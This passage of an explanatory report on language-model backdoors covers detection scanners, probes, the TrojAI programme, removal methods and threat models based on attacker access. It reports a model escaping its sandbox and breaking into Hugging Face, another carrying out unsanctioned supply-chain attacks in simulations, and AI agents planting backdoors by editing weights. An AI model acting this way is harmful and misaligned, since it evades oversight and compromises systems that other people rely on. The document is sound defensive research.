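A candidate trigger can set off the backdoor without matching the real trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the real trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (87.8%) whose backdoor produced one fixed reply, and five of the six trained to write insecure code. For one of those five, the trigger it reconstructed looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

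The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. Most misses occurred because the trigger was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten.

The researchers also compared their scanner with BAIT, which reconstructs the target output instead of the trigger. BAIT found 43%, 92% and 77% of the backdoored models in three model families, while their scanner found 67%, 100% and 83%. They built nearly all the test models themselves, so an independent comparison might give different results.

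Microsoft says its scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed reply, may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and can't examine a model available only through an online service. The researchers tested it only on backdoors inserted by supervised fine-tuning, mostly with fixed triggers, and they expect that attackers could adapt. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) made a backdoor triggered by meaning rather than a fixed string, and found only weak signs of memorisation.

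### Reading the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. It can use the same difference of means as a steering vector:

probe score = *w* · *h*

The defender measures how far an activation *h* extends along *w*, which is the average activation when the backdoor is active minus the average when it isn't. Activation steering would add *w* to the residual stream instead.

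In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the sleeper-agent models described earlier. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, these probes predicted with an AUROC above 99% when the models were about to misbehave. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers built some of the probes from pairs of generic texts with no information about the trigger.

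That result is less useful for checking a downloaded model than it sounds, because a probe detects a backdoor only when it activates. A tester who never supplies the trigger gets no warning. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) also cites later work in which probes were brittle and depended heavily on the proportion of poisoned data.

Reese and colleagues found similar variation in a study of 40 language models. The median AUROC across backdoors, using the best probe for each, was 99.3%. The average was 99.8% if the model had learned to produce the target text immediately after the trigger, but 86.5% if the target could appear anywhere later. The probes were trained on triggered examples, which a defender usually lacks.

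Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, can also distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them to do this almost perfectly in models with a harmless language-switching backdoor. However, the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so a defender who can detect the trigger accurately may still not know what to remove.

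Haselhorst and colleagues look for hidden behaviour without needing examples that contain the trigger. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to match the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the two models should still differ on inputs that do. The researchers then rank other prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ. In tests on 518 groups of prompts, groups related to the hidden behaviour ranked much higher than expected by chance, even though most contained no exact trigger.

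But the prompts included a few hand-specified groups close to the triggers. The researchers argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but a defender with a narrower collection might miss the behaviour. The method also produces a ranking that a person must interpret to judge the model.

A defender may be able to recover a trigger from the behaviour alone. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the target behaviour, learned steering vectors that produced it, and interpreted those vectors to work out the trigger's meaning. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

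### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran TrojAI, a research programme on hidden backdoors. The programme started in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen.

Most of the successful detectors used either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's weights. It is fast and worked well on small models when detection teams had other models for reference, but its accuracy dropped sharply on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computing power, but it was arguably the more successful approach as models grew.

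Both approaches produced false alarms on clean models with natural weaknesses, such as associating cows with grass. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models they were tuned on. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from a single team.

In a round on language models, the four best detectors had a perfect AUROC. Every backdoor in that round used a fixed trigger and a fixed target text, and worked more than 95% of the time. The organisers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05, so how much they reduce detection depends on the models and detectors.

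Ordinary fine-tuning could make a backdoor harder to detect without removing it, if the language-model result holds more widely. Such detectors might fail on models like Zhan's coding agents, in which weakened backdoors survived fine-tuning.

Despite the perfect scores, the final report calls large language models a "security crisis" and says they make traditional detection methods obsolete. The two findings are compatible because the programme did not test frontier models, and a trigger that depends on meaning or the course of a conversation is much harder to reconstruct than a fixed string.

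### Finding a Lazarus edit without the original

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a defender could find Lazarus edits without clean weights for comparison. They used 114 edited checkpoints, all variants of three base models, and 103 clean ones.

Two AI models first acted as auditors. Each had up to two hours with each checkpoint and received no hint about the trigger or the location of the edit.

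| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

GPT-6 Astra detected more of the edits than Claude Opus 5.5 but never labeled a model as clean. Claude Opus 5.5 usually labeled the clean models correctly but also labeled 47 of the edited models as clean.

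The researchers then used clues from such audits and their knowledge of the attack to build an automatic detector based on statistics of individual neurons' weights. On checkpoints held back for testing, it caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 2% to 26%. The edited models used for training and testing came from the same three base models and the same attack, so the detector may do worse on other edits.

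#### Why most alarms would be false

An alarm from a detector like this would usually be wrong if altered checkpoints were rare. Let *p* be the share of checkpoints that are altered, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Then

share of flagged checkpoints that are altered = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If one checkpoint in 1,000 is altered, the probability that a flagged checkpoint is actually altered is 0.000914 / (0.000914 + 0.0969), or about 0.9%. The table applies the measured rates to 100,000 checkpoints, of which 100 are altered.

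| Method | Altered checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | Share of flagged that are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic detector | 91 | 9,668 | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73 | 970 | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | 1,940 | 2.8% |

GPT-6 Astra's 7.0% is very uncertain because its advantage is based on a single false alarm among 103 clean models. The automatic detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for half of the checkpoints it flags to be altered. Testers would have to run it on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm to establish a rate that low with 95% confidence.

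The detector could still reduce the number of models that need closer examination from 100,000 to fewer than 10,000. An unflagged checkpoint would have about a 1 in 10,500 chance of having been altered, down from 1 in 1,000 before screening. Both figures assume that attackers use the kind of edit the detector was built to find.

Other scanners that work without the original weights have similar trouble confirming that a model is clean. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled clean models "suspicious" because they also contained anomalies.

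### Comparison with the original checkpoint

A defender who has the original weights can detect tampering much more easily, by subtracting them from the current weights. If nobody has otherwise changed the model, only the seven edited neurons will show a nonzero difference. Without the original weights, the defender has to judge whether seven neurons look odd among the 12,000 or more in a layer, all of which differ from one another.

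If a copy of a model should be identical to the original, the defender only needs to compare their cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the files. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and for a secure hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. False alarms and missed changes are therefore practically impossible.

Checking fine-tuned copies takes more judgement because their weights are supposed to differ from the base model's. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before use and after each update. Fine-tuning usually changes weights broadly, while a Lazarus edit makes large changes to a few groups. Even so, Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft warns that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

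Fine-tuning that plants a backdoor may also change weights broadly, so the difference from the base model could look like ordinary training. If the poisoned data was in the pretraining set, the base model has the backdoor too, and subtracting its weights shows nothing unusual.

#### Provenance and signing

A defender who compares a model with its original needs a reason to trust the original. A model's provenance is the record of who made it, which model it came from and how others have changed it since. Zeng and colleagues recommend that developers put this record in a signed manifest. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether the record or the model has changed since. Standards such as C2PA, which began as a way to authenticate photographs and other media, now cover AI models.

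A signature would have helped someone who downloaded PoisonGPT thinking it came from EleutherAI, because Mithril could not have produced EleutherAI's signature, but it wouldn't have helped someone who trusted Mithril. A signature only shows who vouches for a file. The file may still be unsafe, because a developer can unknowingly sign a model that an employee or a poisoned dataset has already compromised. The operator also has to repeat the check after installation, because an intruder could replace the file later.

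### Checking the training data

Developers who have the training data can try to neutralize poisoned examples before training. Older methods search for these examples by clustering or looking for statistical outliers. Halloran and Bhatt instead have another language model rewrite every fine-tuning example, with similar harmless examples for reference.

They tested this on four models with 1 to 8 billion weights and five backdoor attacks that made the models comply with harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate under rewriting and under other defences.

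| Defence | When it acts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | Before training | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without examples | Before training | 40.2% |
| CROW, which trains layers to respond consistently | During training | 68.6% |
| Quantisation | After training | 71.5% |
| CLEANGEN, which replaces suspicious tokens | While the model writes | 49.0% |
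| Changing how the program picks tokens | While the model writes | 67.1% |

Rewriting with examples raised the total running time in one test from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, while CLEANGEN raised it to 33.7. But a trigger that still works 31% of the time is a serious danger, and the rate was 44.6% in the largest model. The experiment used small fine-tuning datasets, and rewriting trillions of tokens of pretraining text would take far more computation. A company that downloads a finished checkpoint also has no training examples to rewrite.

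### Backdoors that no detector can find

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three other computer scientists proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

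"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to backdoor any classifier so that defenders who can only send inputs can't detect the change. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the attacker's secret key. Even a defender who can query both the original and the altered model can't find an input on which they differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does most of modern cryptography. The backdoor also survives further training by gradient descent. The proof doesn't cover a defender who can read the weights.

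Another result does cover a defender who has the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker trains the model normally on unaltered data, but tampers with the random numbers that training starts from. To detect this, a defender would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable, though nobody has proved it.

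The theorem therefore rules out a detector that works on every model regardless of how it was trained. It doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a transformer, and according to the paper, poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. The theorem also doesn't rule out detecting tampering by comparing a model's weights with those of an honest original, because it assumes that the attacker trained the model and the defender has no such original.

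#### Replies to the theorem

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data can't get this kind of protection. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for what counts as a trigger and trains a model on 1,000 inputs labelled according to that rule. If the backdoor works, the model has learned the rule from those 1,000 examples, so a defender with 1,000 labelled examples of their own could learn it by running the same training.

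Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. When the secret rule was easy, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together, but both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem.

The proof does not cover attackers who, as in the 2022 paper, edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers. It also assumes the defender has a representative set of triggered inputs, and Kaneko points out that access to the weights does not provide one. The result is therefore more useful after an attack has left examples behind than when a company is deciding whether to trust a new model.

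*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that defenders can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The method works if the correct answer for one input can be calculated from the answers for other, random inputs. Suppose a model should multiply any number from 0 to 100 by 3 and give the remainder after division by 101, but a backdoor makes it answer wrongly for 20. The user picks a random number, such as 50, and asks the model about 70 (20 + 50) and 50. The answers are 8 and 49. Subtracting gives −41, and adding 101 gives 60, the correct answer for 20.

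Each of the two questions is random on its own, so the chance that either hits the one bad input is at most 2 in 101. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer reduces the risk further. Open-ended requests to a chatbot have no obvious structure of this kind, so the method doesn't yet offer much protection for language models.

### Removal

The most dependable remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the tampering, because it doesn't require anyone to find or understand the backdoor. The developer then has to repeat any later training without the poisoned data. If no clean checkpoint exists, the developer can only retrain the model or remove parts of it.

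#### Targeted retraining

Retraining works best when the defender knows the trigger, as in the small project described earlier, so a scanner that reconstructs the trigger could help with removal as well as detection. But *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could set off the backdoors it studied. A developer who trains against one reconstructed string should test variations of it afterwards.

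Some methods can remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In targeted latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's activations to encourage bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested. Iwahana and colleagues use a dummy backdoor to remove the unknown one, relying on internal mechanisms that the two share.

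#### Pruning

Pruning means deleting neurons or other parts of a model, usually by setting their weights to zero. An older defence, fine-pruning, deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the model to repair any damage. A backdoor may depend on such neurons because they do little until the trigger appears. Zeng and colleagues note that the neurons in a Lazarus edit would be candidates for fine-pruning, but they did not test whether it removes the backdoor.

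*LLM Forensics* reports that suppressing selected features in the residual stream could stop the language switch. This defence is a form of activation steering, so the operator has to apply it on every run.

TrojAI's teams also tried pruning, fine-tuning and distillation. Reese and colleagues say two of these methods show promise for lowering attack success while preserving normal accuracy, but warn that a defender can't be certain a treated model is clean.

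### Whether a model can notice steering

Run-time steering leaves the checkpoint unchanged, so checking the checkpoint would not reveal it. An inspector could instead examine the operator's software. The model could also be trained to report when somebody is steering it.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion weights to detect whether a vector had been added to the residual stream and identify the concept it represented. They trained the models on vectors for 500 concepts, such as "London", added about two thirds of the way through the network, then tested them on 121 new concepts.

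The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the steering vectors and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. Without the training, no model detected more than 8.1%. None of the trained models reported steering in the main control trials, which had no steering.

Weak steering is harder to notice because a model's activations vary naturally from one prompt to the next. For a vector *v* added at strength *α*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa measure how far it stands out from this variation:

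signal-to-noise ratio = *α*√(*v*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*v*)

*Σ* describes the natural variation in every direction. If *v* is 3 units long and activations along it naturally have a standard deviation of 6, the ratio is 0.5 at a strength of 1, 2 at a strength of 4, and 4 at a strength of 8. An ideal detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect about 13%, 64% and 99% of these interventions. Detection jumped similarly in the experiments, where one model, Gemma 2 9B, detected no vectors at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

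The models trained to detect steering almost never noticed vectors calculated by other methods if those vectors pointed in directions unlike the ones used in training, even when they were just as long. A model's report of no steering is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

Noticing the vector also didn't help the models resist it. The researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often after the training than before. In Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the answer they were steered towards.

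The training had other harmful effects. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before training. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the LoRA change at 90% strength raised that score to only 33.2%, without reducing detection.

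## Whether the need for access limits the threat

Detection and removal are unreliable, but that matters less if few attackers can alter a model in the first place. The case for a limited threat has three steps:

1. Model-exploiting attacks require write access, meaning the ability to change the training data, the weights or the running computation.
2. Few attackers have write access to a widely used model.
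3. Those who have it can cause harm more easily in other ways.

The argument is strongest as a comparison with other attacks, because it can then hold even if backdoors and steering work. An intruder who can overwrite a checkpoint on a company's servers can often also copy customer records, demand a ransom or add ordinary malware to the company's software. These attacks all bring quick results, whereas a backdoor is useful to the intruder only if it survives later training, the model reaches someone worth attacking and the trigger appears in the model's input.

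Attackers outside the company often don't need write access either. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes a flaw in a tool that runs Anthropic's coding agent inside software projects on GitHub. An attacker could cause the tool to expose a project's secrets just by supplying text on GitHub for the agent to process. A March report by Microsoft (2026) on how attackers use AI likewise describes them using models' ordinary abilities and jailbreaks. On this view, a defender with limited time should deal with prompts, passwords and malware before weights.

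The comparison can be put as a product of probabilities:

chance of harm = *w* × *a* × *t* × *s* × *u*

Here *w* is the chance that the attacker gets write access, *a* the chance that somebody then uses the altered model where it matters, and *t* the chance that the trigger comes up. The attack success rate after any later training is *s*, and the chance that nothing blocks the result is *u*. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If every step had a 50% chance of succeeding, the whole attack would have about a 3% chance.

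### Levels of access

The table runs from the least access to the most.

| Access | Attack it permits | Who has it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Prompt-based attacks, or setting off a backdoor that someone else planted | Any user | Safety training and the provider's filters |
| Publishing text on the web | Poisoning pretraining data | Anyone | Data filters, and no control over later training |
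| Supplying fine-tuning or preference data | Poisoning post-training | Contractors and publishers of datasets | Checks on the data |
| Using a company's fine-tuning service | A backdoor in the customer's own version | Customers | Other people don't normally use that version |
| Publishing a checkpoint or adapter | A backdoor or a stored steering edit | Anyone with an account on a model-sharing site | Victims have to choose the altered file |
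| Publishing an interpretability tool | Hidden steering | Anyone with such an account | Victims have to run the model with the tool inserted |
| Overwriting a stored checkpoint | A backdoor or steering edit in a model already in use | Insiders and intruders | Access controls, hashes and signatures |
| Controlling the serving software | Run-time steering, or swapping in another model | The operator, insiders and intruders | Access controls and checks on the software |

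Only the last two rows involve an attacker who works for the company or has broken into it, which is the kind of attacker the argument from access depends on. Run-time steering needs control of the serving software or a tool that the operator installs, whereas strangers can plant a backdoor in several ways. The argument is therefore more convincing for steering than for backdoors.

### Attacks that never touch the model

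An attacker who publishes poisoned text technically has write access to training data, so the first step of the argument holds, but everyone has that kind of access. The attacker doesn't control the result, however, and backdoors that issue a harmful command were unreliable at low doses of poisoned text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says its joint work on the subject suggests that data poisoning may be easier than people had believed.

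Interpretability tools offer another way in. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation *h* into a list of features, and a decoder, which builds an activation back up from that list:

*z* = encoder(*h*) and *h*′ = decoder(*z*)

Researchers can use the features to study a model without steering it. To steer it, they insert the autoencoder into the model so that *h*′ replaces *h* in the residual stream, and turn individual features up or down. Every later layer then depends on the decoder's output.

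In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered only the autoencoder's decoder. In their scenario, the attacker publishes the altered autoencoder and has no further contact with the victim, who runs an unmodified language model with trusted software. Because the encoder is unchanged, the victim sees the same features for any given activation as with the original autoencoder, but the reconstruction steers the model towards the behaviour the attacker chose.

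The researchers made three models add a harmless line to the programs they wrote, and tested them on 139 programming tasks. They then made a version meant to add the line only when the prompt contained a trigger. In the table, a task counts as a success for that version only if the line appeared with the trigger and not without it.

| Model | Constant version, median across layers | Constant version, range across layers | Triggered version, median | Triggered version, best layer |
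|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.4% | 84.2%–98.6% | 9.0% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 87.8% | 66.9%–95.0% | 10.1% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% | 50.4%–97.8% | 14.0% | 68.3% |

The constant version worked at every layer, but the triggered version was unreliable at almost every layer outside Gemma's early ones. In Gemma, it succeeded on at least 95% of tasks at each of the first ten layers, but on only 7.9% at the next. An attacker would publish a tool for a layer that works, so the median understates the danger. But Ahlers and colleagues trained only once per layer, so the best of about 30 results is partly luck.

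Inserting an autoencoder can also impair a model's performance without any tampering, which limits who would use one in a real product. Llama solved 67.6% of the programming tasks without an autoencoder and a median of 20.1% with the original one inserted. With the altered one it solved 33.8%, so a user comparing the two might have preferred the altered one. In Gemma and Qwen, the alteration changed the median score by less than two percentage points. Standard measures of an autoencoder's quality also often changed little, although one of the Qwen autoencoders became visibly worse.

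This attack persists as long as the altered file does, but it affects only people who run the model with that file inserted. Removing the file restores the model's original behaviour. Comparing the model's checkpoint with the original wouldn't reveal the attack, because the two are identical. Ahlers and colleagues suggest signing autoencoders and comparing the model's behaviour with and without them, but didn't test either defence.

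In both routes, the person with write access need not be the attacker. A developer who collects poisoned text, or a researcher who installs an altered tool, unknowingly makes the change for the attacker.

### Who can alter a model that other people use

The claim that few attackers have write access is plausible for the weights behind a large commercial chatbot but false for open-weight models, because anyone can download one, remove its refusal direction and use it to help with a crime. The attacker is then also the user, so nobody else has to adopt the model and no trigger has to appear. The capability of the models available for download limits this threat.

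Harming other users of an open-weight model is harder, since they have to load the altered copy. *TrojanMaxxing*, the study of backdoors in models that read images and text, assumes an attacker who uploads a modified model to a sharing site, perhaps under a name close to the original's, as with PoisonGPT. It points out that users may let an AI agent choose which model to download. Whether the agent checks the publisher's name then depends on how well it is set up.

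A single altered checkpoint can also reach people who have never visited such a site. If a company fine-tunes the checkpoint and sells the result, any backdoor that survives fine-tuning will be in the product, and customers may not know which base model the product uses. The attacker needs write access only to the checkpoint, not to the finished product.

Models that a company develops itself are also at risk. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft notes that an attacker could get the access that Lazarus requires through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Employees and AI agents working for the company may already have this access. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software or data that others will install, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks don't necessarily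 involve a model's weights, but an agent with permission to save checkpoints would have the same opportunity to tamper with them as a dishonest employee.

#### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder got into Hugging Face's internal systems. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) says the attack began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software to run code on one of its machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

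The intruder was an AI system. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had been involved (Fortune, 2026). According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), one of them had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where it was taking a cybersecurity test, and no human directed the attack.

Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It said it had verified its own software packages as clean, but for public models and datasets it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. It published the statement on models within days of detecting the intrusion, before it had finished its assessment.

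The incident is evidence against relying on a distribution site's security. It didn't involve a backdoored model, and Hugging Face didn't say whether the stolen credentials would have let the intruder replace a popular checkpoint. Downloaders who compared a model's hash with one its developer had published elsewhere would have had some protection even if the intruder had altered the site's own records.

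### Whether attackers have easier options

The last step of the argument is usually right for an intruder who is already inside the organisation they want to harm. At Hugging Face, the intruder obtained data and credentials directly and did not need a backdoor. Altering a model would have been slower and less certain.

An attacker who publishes a backdoored checkpoint has no access to the victim's records or network. They cannot steal or sabotage directly, as an intruder could, but the backdoor would provide access. If the victim gives an agent that uses the model permission to run commands, the attacker's command runs with that permission, on a machine the attacker may have no other way to reach from the internet.

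TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration of this with Lazarus. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft altered a model with eight billion weights and had it repair a server. The agent worked normally for three turns. When a particular error appeared, it issued a command to download and run an outside program. The attacker didn't have to be connected to the machine, or even know that the repair was happening.

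A delay can also help the attacker. An ordinary intruder has to stay hidden for as long as the attack lasts, but someone who has altered a checkpoint can leave. Even if the victim later changes every password and closes the route the attacker used, the altered model remains in service until somebody replaces it.

The harm from a backdoor can outlast the model. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) tested a backdoor that makes a model write a fixed cryptographic key into code. The best version reproduced the full key, up to 100 characters long, whenever the trigger was present, and none of it otherwise. Anyone who knows such a key may be able to read data that the program encrypts with it. If a company put that code into a product, replacing the model would not remove the key.

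Some backdoors let an attacker do things that breaking into computers wouldn't easily allow. The backdoored image filters in *TrojanMaxxing* label almost any picture safe after the attacker makes an invisible change to it. An attacker could use this to repeatedly post banned images through the ordinary upload page. The closest alternative is an adversarial example, which works without altering the model but may take new work for each image and may stop working when the operator updates the filter.

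These advantages matter only if the attacker has no easier way to attack the same victim. An agent that reads web pages is also vulnerable to prompt injection, which an attacker would normally try first. A backdoor becomes more attractive as defences against prompt injection improve, or when the agent never reads text from strangers.

### Falling cost and skill

*TrojanMaxxing* reports what the editing step costs. In its November 2026 experiments, two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, edited the weights of five small open-weight models directly, without any training. Three of the edited models screened images for unsafe content, and two read text in images.

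Seven of the eight attempts produced a working backdoor. The attack success rate was 93% to 100% for the image filters and 78% to 100% for the text readers, and scores on ordinary images hardly changed. The edits changed at most 0.023% of a target's weights. Each completed backdoor cost about $10 to $29 in AI model fees, and the runs on image filters took from one to about two and a half hours. Anthropic's safety filters stopped the other attempt, so a provider can block such work, but it did so in only one of the eight attempts.

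The fees don't cover the computer with a powerful graphics processor or the time the researchers spent building the test environment, writing the instructions and setting up the scoring system. None of the targets had more than 4.3 billion weights. Even so, an attack clearly takes less skill than it used to. TechRadar reports that Papailiopoulos found the Lazarus technique by asking Claude to investigate whether anyone could backdoor a model without retraining it, and that Claude worked out much of the method by itself.

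Defenders benefit from the same skill. *TrojanMaxxing* tested an AI agent that had read-only access to each model's weights but had no clean copy for comparison and could not run the model. The agent identified all seven altered models and raised no false alarms on clean ones. Seven is a small sample, and a method that misses a third of alterations would still catch all seven about 6% of the time. Two AI auditors did worse on the Lazarus edits, with one missing more than a quarter of them and the other nearly half.

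#### Breaking into networks

Getting write access to a company's stored weights may require breaking into its network, which has also become easier. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. Eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved a much harder network in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. That network had stronger security controls, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

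*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 adds that the test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

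Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found clearer limits in tests of attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. A well-defended AI company may be closer to that category than to AISI's simulation.

The safeguards on commercial models would matter less if open-weight models, which people can download, were as capable. AISI found in July 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. If that lag held, open-weight models would match GPT-6.2 Astra in the first half of 2027. But AISI cautions that its finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the most recent jumps in ability.

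#### What cheaper attacks change

The $50 for the network and the $30 for the edit can't be added to get the price of backdooring a commercial model. The two experiments had different targets, and nobody has demonstrated the whole sequence against a defended company. The sum also leaves out everything that has to happen after the edit.

In the formula, easier intrusion raises *w*, the chance of getting write access. This weakens the claim that few attackers can get in, but it doesn't make a backdoor the intruder's best choice, because theft and ransom become easier by the same amount. If editing becomes easier, the chance for any one altered model changes little, but an attacker can produce more of them.

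Suppose an attacker publishes altered checkpoints, so *w* is 1, and use invented values of 1% for *a*, 50% for *t*, 90% for *s* and 40% for *u*. One checkpoint then has a 0.18% chance of causing harm, and a thousand have an 83% chance of causing harm at least once (1 − 0.9982¹⁰⁰⁰). At $30 each, the thousand edits would cost $30,000. If better controls on agents cut *u* to 4%, the chance of harm from the thousand checkpoints would fall to about 16%.

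The calculation overstates the attacker's chances because it assumes that the thousand attempts are independent. Uploads by one person tend to resemble one another, so a site that finds one can search for the rest. Most copies of a well-known model would also attract few users, however many copies were uploaded. Low cost therefore helps an attacker most where attempts are hard to connect and people regularly install models from publishers they don't know.

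### Real attacks and demonstrations

Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus when it published the technique in November 2026, according to both Pogorelec and Kobie (2026, *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*). Other well-documented cases were not attacks through altered weights either.

| Case | Status | What happened to a model |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT | Public demonstration | Its makers changed a fact stored in the weights |
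| Lazarus and *TrojanMaxxing* | Research demonstrations | Researchers planted backdoors by editing weights |
| Altered sparse autoencoders | Research demonstration | The model stayed the same, but a tool inserted into it steered it |
| Fake privacy filter on Hugging Face | Real attack | The upload delivered malware |
| DeepSeek-R1's political refusals | Behaviour of a released model | The refusals were in the model, but nobody has established the intent |
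| Hugging Face intrusion | Real attack | The company found no tampering with public models |

None of these is a confirmed case of an attacker using a backdoor or activation steering against real users of a language model. Researchers have studied backdoors in neural networks since at least 2017, so the lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that attackers have preferred other methods, which fits the last step of the argument.

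The evidence has two weaknesses. Microsoft's statement came at the time of publication, when few attackers can have known the technique, so it doesn't cover what they did afterwards. A successful backdoor would also be hard to recognise. If an agent ran a malicious command, investigators might blame injected text or a mistake by the model, and without the original weights they could have trouble proving that a backdoor was the cause. A backdoor that hasn't yet been triggered would leave no incident to investigate.

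A hidden backdoor can do harm only if a victim uses the altered model and the trigger occurs. Getting people to use the model is hard for an attacker who uploads a copy under an unfamiliar name, but easier for an intruder who overwrites a checkpoint that people already use. If the trigger occurs in ordinary use, as a date does, the attacker doesn't have to supply it but can't control who sets it off.

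### Closed services, open weights and self-hosted agents

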